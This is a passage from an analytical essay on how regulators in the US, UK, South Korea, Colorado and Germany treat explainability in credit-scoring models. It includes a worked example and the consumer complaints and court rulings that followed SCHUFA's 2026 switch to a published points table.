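The CFPB addressed black-box models in two circulars. In a press release on the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. This included models so opaque that the lender itself cannot accurately identify the reasons, according to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB came close to favouring readable models, warning that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

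The second circular concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI could not rely on that checklist when none of the reasons accurately described its decision. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted existing law, so withdrawing them did not change Regulation B or its commentary. A lender must still give accurate, specific reasons, and the rules contain no exception for complicated models. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders about post-hoc methods and a document that applicants could easily cite.

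### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also examine credit models because a bad one can cost a bank money. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which was the main guidance on model risk for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

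The new guidance favours readable models only indirectly. It treats complexity as one source of a model's inherent risk, and recommends more rigorous testing for models that are more complex or more important to the business. A bank that replaces its scorecard with boosted trees should therefore expect to do more testing. The bank can judge whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it, but for some models the guidance considers "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models more practical. A bank that compared its black box with a scorecard would learn the scorecard's accuracy, which Rudin's milder rule would require it to report, but under the guidance it could keep the result to itself.

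The guidance also covers models from outside suppliers, who may refuse to share their code or data. The bank should still understand the model's design and performance. This advice addresses the partial understanding that half of the firms reported in the 2024 British survey.

Most fitted scorecards are probably models under the guidance, which defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory and excludes simple arithmetic such as that in spreadsheets. A loan officer needs only simple arithmetic to use a scorecard, but a statistical method produced the points. A bank might still argue that a very short scorecard is not a model.

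The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many people had found the 2011 version too prescriptive. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

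### Britain and South Korea

British guidance states a clearer preference for interpretable models. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, advises organisations to use a black box only after considering its risks, and only with additional tools that make its results explainable enough for the field. It also distinguishes six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the wider impact. A table of coefficients helps mostly with explaining the reasons for the decision.

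This guidance isn't binding either. The legal duties come from data protection law, which Parliament relaxed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make more decisions without human involvement, but people can still get information about significant ones, contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

South Korean law requires companies to explain "high-impact" AI systems, which include those used for loan screening and hiring. The AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the list also includes student assessment, and the government can add other uses. Companies must give a meaningful explanation of the system's results and the main criteria behind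 them, along with a summary of the training data, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Under the draft decree described in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, they would also have to publish the key points of their explanation methods on their websites.

South Korea's duty to explain AI results applies only as far as is technically possible, according to *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, a summary by the software company FairNow. A lender with a large neural network might be able to use this exception, but a lender with a linear model never could, because it can always explain its results. Unless Korean regulators read the exception narrowly, it could reward companies for choosing models that are hard to explain. By contrast, the European Court of Justice has ruled that complexity does not excuse an organisation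 from explaining its decisions.

### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, but it exempts medical devices under federal oversight and many health-care organisations.

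The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an organisation to describe in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse decision, what it decided and what role the tool played. The person can then get instructions for correcting the data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained human reconsider the decision. They can't demand correction of a score or prediction. The refused applicant could therefore have the false missed payment removed, but would need human review to get the 57% reconsidered.

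The law covers tools that produce scores by computation, whether or not they learned from data. It can therefore cover a scorecard even if loan officers chose every point by hand, while the EU's AI Act would not. But the law excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. A lender that calculated the loan formula in a spreadsheet might try to use this exclusion. Its success would depend partly on whether fitting a logistic regression counts as machine learning.

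The law itself doesn't mention principal reasons, but in August the attorney general's office proposed adding them in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under this draft, an organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse result breaks the law. The organisation would also have to disclose any score that was a principal reason and identify the data behind it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose supplier can't give reasons for individual results. A readable model would easily meet the requirement to explain, and a black box with good enough post-hoc explanations might too, since the draft doesn't prescribe a method.

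The change would affect lenders least. The August draft accepts a federal adverse-action notice if the lender adds information about the tool and the applicant's rights and sends it within 30 days. The rules would matter more in hiring, housing and welfare, where many people have had no comparable right to know the reasons for a decision.

The attorney general's office revised the draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that people could still request their exact scores and use them to work out how a model operates. For a linear model, this worry is justified. The loan formula has four unknown numbers, so four applicants with sufficiently different files could normally find them all by comparing their files and exact probabilities. The Chamber also wants the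 rules to exempt tools that only apply cutoffs or if-then rules set by people.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information, including its parameters and the output about them. The California rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a decision-maker. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Colorado law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on time. Colorado's attorney general has to adopt the final rules by 1 January, and the August draft's wording on principal reasons could still change.

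## The German SCHUFA credit score since 2026

SCHUFA is a private credit agency that collects data from German banks, phone companies and retailers, and tells them how reliably a customer is likely to pay. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a study by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), cites SCHUFA's figure of about 68 million people on file, nearly the whole adult population. Opening a current account or signing a phone contract often triggers a check. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA replaced its secret formulas with a table of points that anyone can add up, which makes it possible to see how people react to a readable model that affects them.

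### The old scores

The old scores were black boxes mainly because their calculation was secret. In a conference talk, Blasek (2025) named logistic regression as the method and blamed the law for the opacity. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ruled in 2014 that the formula, the weights and the comparison groups were trade secrets. The supervisory authority could see how SCHUFA calculated its scores, but the people being scored could not.

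Each person also had several scores. In one of Blasek's examples, a person has a basic score of 99.62% and separate scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks, 9988 for mail order and 9986 for shops. The person cannot tell from these numbers what to check or change.

Sources differ widely on how many inputs the old model used. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a bank's guide for customers, puts the number at about 250 data points. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in 2022 that the bank score used 17 parameters and was one of dozens of scores. SCHUFA confirms neither figure in its own documents, writing only that it reduced the number of scores and criteria. It groups the inputs to the older sector scores into data types, and says that a single type, previous payment defaults, can cover the number, kind and duration of the defaults. The two figures may therefore be counts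 of different things, and neither is a reliable measure of the old formula's size.

### Adding up one person's score

SCHUFA assigns points for each of the new score's twelve criteria and adds them up, with no interactions between criteria, so the score is an ordinary scorecard. Banks, phone companies, online shops and consumers all get the same number.

Suppose a woman moved for a new job eight months ago. She has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years and a credit card for five. In the past year she asked one bank about another card but didn't take it, and two online shops checked her credit several months apart. She has never had an instalment loan or a payment problem. Suppose also that she gets full points on the last three criteria in the table. The maximums for those three come from Expatica, a website for foreigners in Germany, and Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, and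 the other figures are SCHUFA's.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 5 years | 59 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0 to 117 | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0 to 99 | Two | 71 |
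| Status of instalment loans | 0 to 19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | 0 or 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 or 38 | Done | 38 |
| New instalment loans, past year | up to 66 | Full points | 66 |
| Longest remaining loan term | up to 61 | Full points | 61 |
| Most recent credit line | up to 36 | Full points | 36 |
| Total | 100 to 999 | | 741 |

A consumer with 741 points is 35 short of the top band, which starts at 776 according to Expatica. She can work out what would close the gap, which she would have had to guess under the old system. SCHUFA gives 117 points for no bank inquiries in the past year and 82 for one, so she will reach exactly 776 when her one inquiry is a year old, if nothing else changes. Ten years at the same address would have given her 57 more points than her eight months did.

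SCHUFA gives 264 points for a clean payment record and at least 100 to everyone else who gets a score. Someone who has just settled a payment problem gets 100 points, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. A settled problem therefore lowers the score by at most 164 points. SCHUFA normally deletes the entry after three years, which raises the score by 112 points at once. BIIA, an industry association, reports that the period can fall to 18 months if someone settles a single default within 100 days.

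If a person has an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the company that a payment problem exists. SCHUFA also gives no score to minors, or to people it has known for less than six months who have no bank contract. A full description of the system therefore needs a few if-then rules as well as the table.

SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, 0 to people who have just got one, 14 after six months and 23 after a year, so someone who gets a first card stays below their old level for more than a year. If the card led to their only bank inquiry, they also lose 35 points for that, which initially lowers their score by 59 points on these two criteria. Similarly, SCHUFA gives 18 points for having no bank contract but only 12 for having had one for a year. It reasons that people without an account can't overdraw it, while banks don't yet know how new customers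 handle their obligations.

The points also do not show how an action changes a person's likelihood of paying. SCHUFA gives 55 points for a mortgage because banks check mortgage applicants thoroughly and such borrowers usually have stable finances. A couple who stretched their budget to buy a house would get the same 55 points, although the loan may have made them more likely to miss a payment. Similarly, people get 38 points for having an identity check on record, whether or not they pay any differently afterwards.

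### What SCHUFA discloses about accuracy

SCHUFA calls the score the world's first "completely transparent" one for credit checks. That may be fair for the calculation, but SCHUFA's explanations of the score do not include an AUC, an error rate or a comparison with the 2016 scores it replaced. SCHUFA also switched from percentages to points for clarity. The woman in the example can check that 741 is the right total, but she cannot learn from it how likely SCHUFA thinks she is to default.

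SCHUFA does give a figure for one criterion, a payment problem settled in the past three years. According to its position paper for lawmakers, *BDSG-Novelle unter den Maßgaben des Koalitionsvertrages umsetzen*, people with a settled problem are ten times as likely to default again as people without a payment problem, and outsiders validated the calculation. This is a good reason to include the criterion, but it shows little about the accuracy of the whole score. Suppose 2% of people with a clean record default, and 20% of people with a settled problem. If 5% of people have a settled problem, this criterion alone gives an AUC of 0.65. If only 1% do, the AUC is 0.54, barely better than guessing, although the risk is still ten times as high.

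SCHUFA changed the model to make it easier to follow. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* describes a talk before the launch in which a SCHUFA representative, Muhle, discussed risk that stays low up to a person's fifth contract and rises with the sixth. SCHUFA chose to concentrate on risks that only rise, such as the risk from new loans, because people find them easier to understand. Muhle also announced another round of validation and an external scientific assessment.

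Restricting the curves in this way may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The loss could well be small, since the old scores apparently came from logistic regression too, and SCHUFA was replacing one additive model with another. But Rudin's claim that readable models are only slightly less accurate can't be checked here without accuracy figures. Someone who prefers testing to explanation would say that SCHUFA should have published those figures rather than an explanation of the score.

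SCHUFA also reports that inquiries now have a weight of around 20%, down from 40% in the bank score. In the table, the two kinds of inquiry account for 216 of the 999 points, or 22%, so the weight seems to be a share of the maximum score. This share shows how far inquiries can move a score, but not how much of the difference between real customers' scores they explain. A coefficient that ignores how common a feature is has the same weakness.

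### Complaints about understanding

More than 900,000 people registered with SCHUFA or its partner bonify in the first five weeks, according to BIIA. Some of those who looked up their score were unhappy with it, and vzbv analysed what they told advisers at consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The cases illustrate what can go wrong, but vzbv warns that they do not show how common such problems are. Advisers wrote up especially striking cases, and people who were satisfied with their score had little reason to visit an advice centre.

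Many of the people could see their points but still didn't understand what had happened to them. Several said their rating fell when the system changed, for example from "excellent" to "acceptable", although their finances had not changed. One man's rating rose under the old system and dropped sharply a day later under the new one.

SCHUFA's points table shows why someone has 741 points today, but not why their score fell when the formula changed. Explaining the fall takes both formulas, and SCHUFA never published the old one. It had told consumers that the old and new values were not comparable, which is true but doesn't explain the fall. In an experiment, researchers would probably count consumers whose score fell as understanding the model because they could calculate its output, even though they wanted to know why their score had fallen.

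Others who asked SCHUFA got a general description of the procedure or no reply. One person wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he provided a certificate of registration, which he would have had to pay for, and did not tell him where the entry had come from. The address criterion is worth up to 94 points. If SCHUFA wrongly recorded ten years at an address as eight months, the person would lose 57 points. The table makes such an error easy to find and the lost points easy to calculate, as supporters of readable models promise. A better model would not help get the entry corrected, because that depends on SCHUFA's staff and procedures.

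### Complaints about fairness

Other people understood the criteria but thought them unreasonable. They objected to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank or never having needed a credit card. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one of them asked. Some complained that companies' inquiries lowered their score even though they had paid every bill, and that they could not control how often companies inquired.

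A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695. The twelve criteria don't include wealth or income, and SCHUFA states that it doesn't store such information. A survey for the government's advisory council on consumer affairs, conducted under the old system, found that two in three Germans wrongly believed their occupation and wealth counted. The published list of criteria can correct that belief, though the man might still think that a score that leaves out wealth is a poor one.

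A 22-year-old complained that the score treated normal features of his age as risks, and the table gives some support to this. Suppose someone of that age has had a bank account for four years, has no credit card and moved eight months ago. The three criteria that reward long histories give this person 23, 24 and 6 points, or 53 out of a possible 244. Without a mortgage or an instalment loan, the total is 743, even with no payment problems, no inquiries, a verified identity and full points on the three criteria for recent borrowing. A young person can therefore miss the top band by 33 points without any bad behaviour on file.

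vzbv points out that several criteria can count against young people at once, and sees no sign that those affected are a higher risk. SCHUFA replies in effect that statistics show more payment difficulties among people who have recently moved. Neither publishes the default rates that could settle the matter. It also depends on how SCHUFA set the points. If it fitted all twelve criteria together, each one should count only what the others miss. If it set them separately, as lenders do with weights of evidence, young people could lose points several times for the same underlying risk.

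These complaints arose partly because SCHUFA published its scoring table. Under the old system, outsiders didn't know how much the credit-card criterion counted, so they couldn't object to it. The table gives people something specific to dispute, and in that respect the change worked. It can also affect their choices. Some told advisers they felt forced to consider their score before changing providers, so a customer might stay with an expensive bank to protect a few points.

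In the parliamentary question *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, Willnat, Achelwilm and colleagues (2026), members of the party Die Linke, argue that people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow, and ask whether the government sees shortcomings in the transparency of credit scoring. Their description fits the old scores better than the new one, whose arithmetic is simple. Their point that the result depends on a model's assumptions as well as on a person's behaviour applies to both.

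### Scores that consumers do not see

On 30 September 2026, the public broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported on other scores that consumers do not see. The points table explains only one score, so a consumer learns nothing from it about a company's decision based on a different one.

SCHUFA describes its score as a decision-making aid. The company makes the decision and may also consider income, occupation or its own experience with the customer. According to SCHUFA, more and more companies use their own scoring systems. SCHUFA can't tell the woman with 741 points whether that is enough for a loan, because each bank sets its own limit. If a bank feeds the 741 into boosted trees together with fifty other features, she knows exactly how that one input was calculated but would have to ask the bank about the other fifty.

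### When a person can demand the weighting

Four people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores under the old system. In 2023 it sent them tables with their scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, along with the types of data it had used and the default risk for each, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026). They wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide more information, and SCHUFA appealed.

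On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside much of the Dresden judgments. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the GDPR requires SCHUFA to explain a score only if it was decisive for a decision with significant consequences, such as a company's refusal of a contract. This condition follows the European Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on when a score is itself an automated decision.

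The person has to prove that the score was decisive, which is difficult without seeing inside the company. The court therefore ruled that if SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. For example, if a phone company gets the woman's score on Monday and turns her down on Wednesday, she doesn't need an internal memo to show why. Austria's highest administrative court had also required a specific decision in its June ruling, but the presumption makes this requirement much easier to meet in Germany.

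The Federal Court of Justice also held that if the claimants have a right to an explanation, the 2023 letters were insufficient. It sent the cases back to Dresden, where the judges must decide how detailed the explanation has to be. The claimants may reword requests that were too vague, and their legal costs are still undecided.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption because it stops banks and credit agencies from sending people back and forth between them. But she criticises the court for making people wait until they have suffered a disadvantage. Someone who wants to check a score before applying for a flat has no right to learn the weighting, so they may discover an error only after the flat has gone to somebody else.

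The rulings matter less for the new SCHUFA score, whose points anyone can look up without giving a reason, than for scores without a published table, including those of other agencies. SCHUFA's table goes further than the court requires, at least for people whom no company has refused. SCHUFA could presumably withdraw what it published voluntarily, unless another law prevents it.

A regional court in Bayreuth had ruled more favorably for the claimant in April 2025. It ordered a credit agency to tell her which scores and probabilities it had passed on, which of her stored data it had used, and how each item had counted and with what weight. The court held that general information about the calculation was not enough, and it rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the rest. It also held that people can claim compensation if opaque automated processing leaves them feeling powerless.

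By contrast, another Bavarian decision published the same year found no automated decision where a company receives the score as one criterion among several and keeps real discretion. The October rulings partly settle this disagreement by requiring the score to have been decisive and presuming that it was decisive after a refusal. They leave open whether other agencies must disclose the weight of each item, as the Bayreuth court demanded.

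### Section 37a

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026. It gives agencies a legal basis for credit scoring, which they have needed since the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can count as an automated decision. The court had expressed doubts about the existing German provision, section 31.

Parliament first debated a draft in May 2024 but didn't pass it before its term ended. SCHUFA supported the draft in principle, though it asked for clearer rules on using the data to prevent fraud and for a distinction between banks' internal scores and credit agencies' scores. Lawmakers eventually added the section to the act that implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

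vzbv describes section 37a as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements for transparency, comprehensibility and the use of data. Individuals must still enforce their rights under the GDPR. A refused applicant who wants the weighting of an unpublished score will therefore probably still have to rely on the conditions that the Federal Court of Justice set in October.

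In June, vzbv was unsure whether the new rules would reliably cover every external credit score. The doubt is reasonable because a 2025 paper for lawmakers argued that Germany can regulate scoring only where the score strongly influences the decision. A score that a bank uses as one input among many could fall outside the section, even if the applicant never sees it. vzbv also asked how lawmakers would prevent features unrelated to payment from unfairly disadvantaging people, what would happen in hardship cases, and how anyone would ensure that the data and models are valid.
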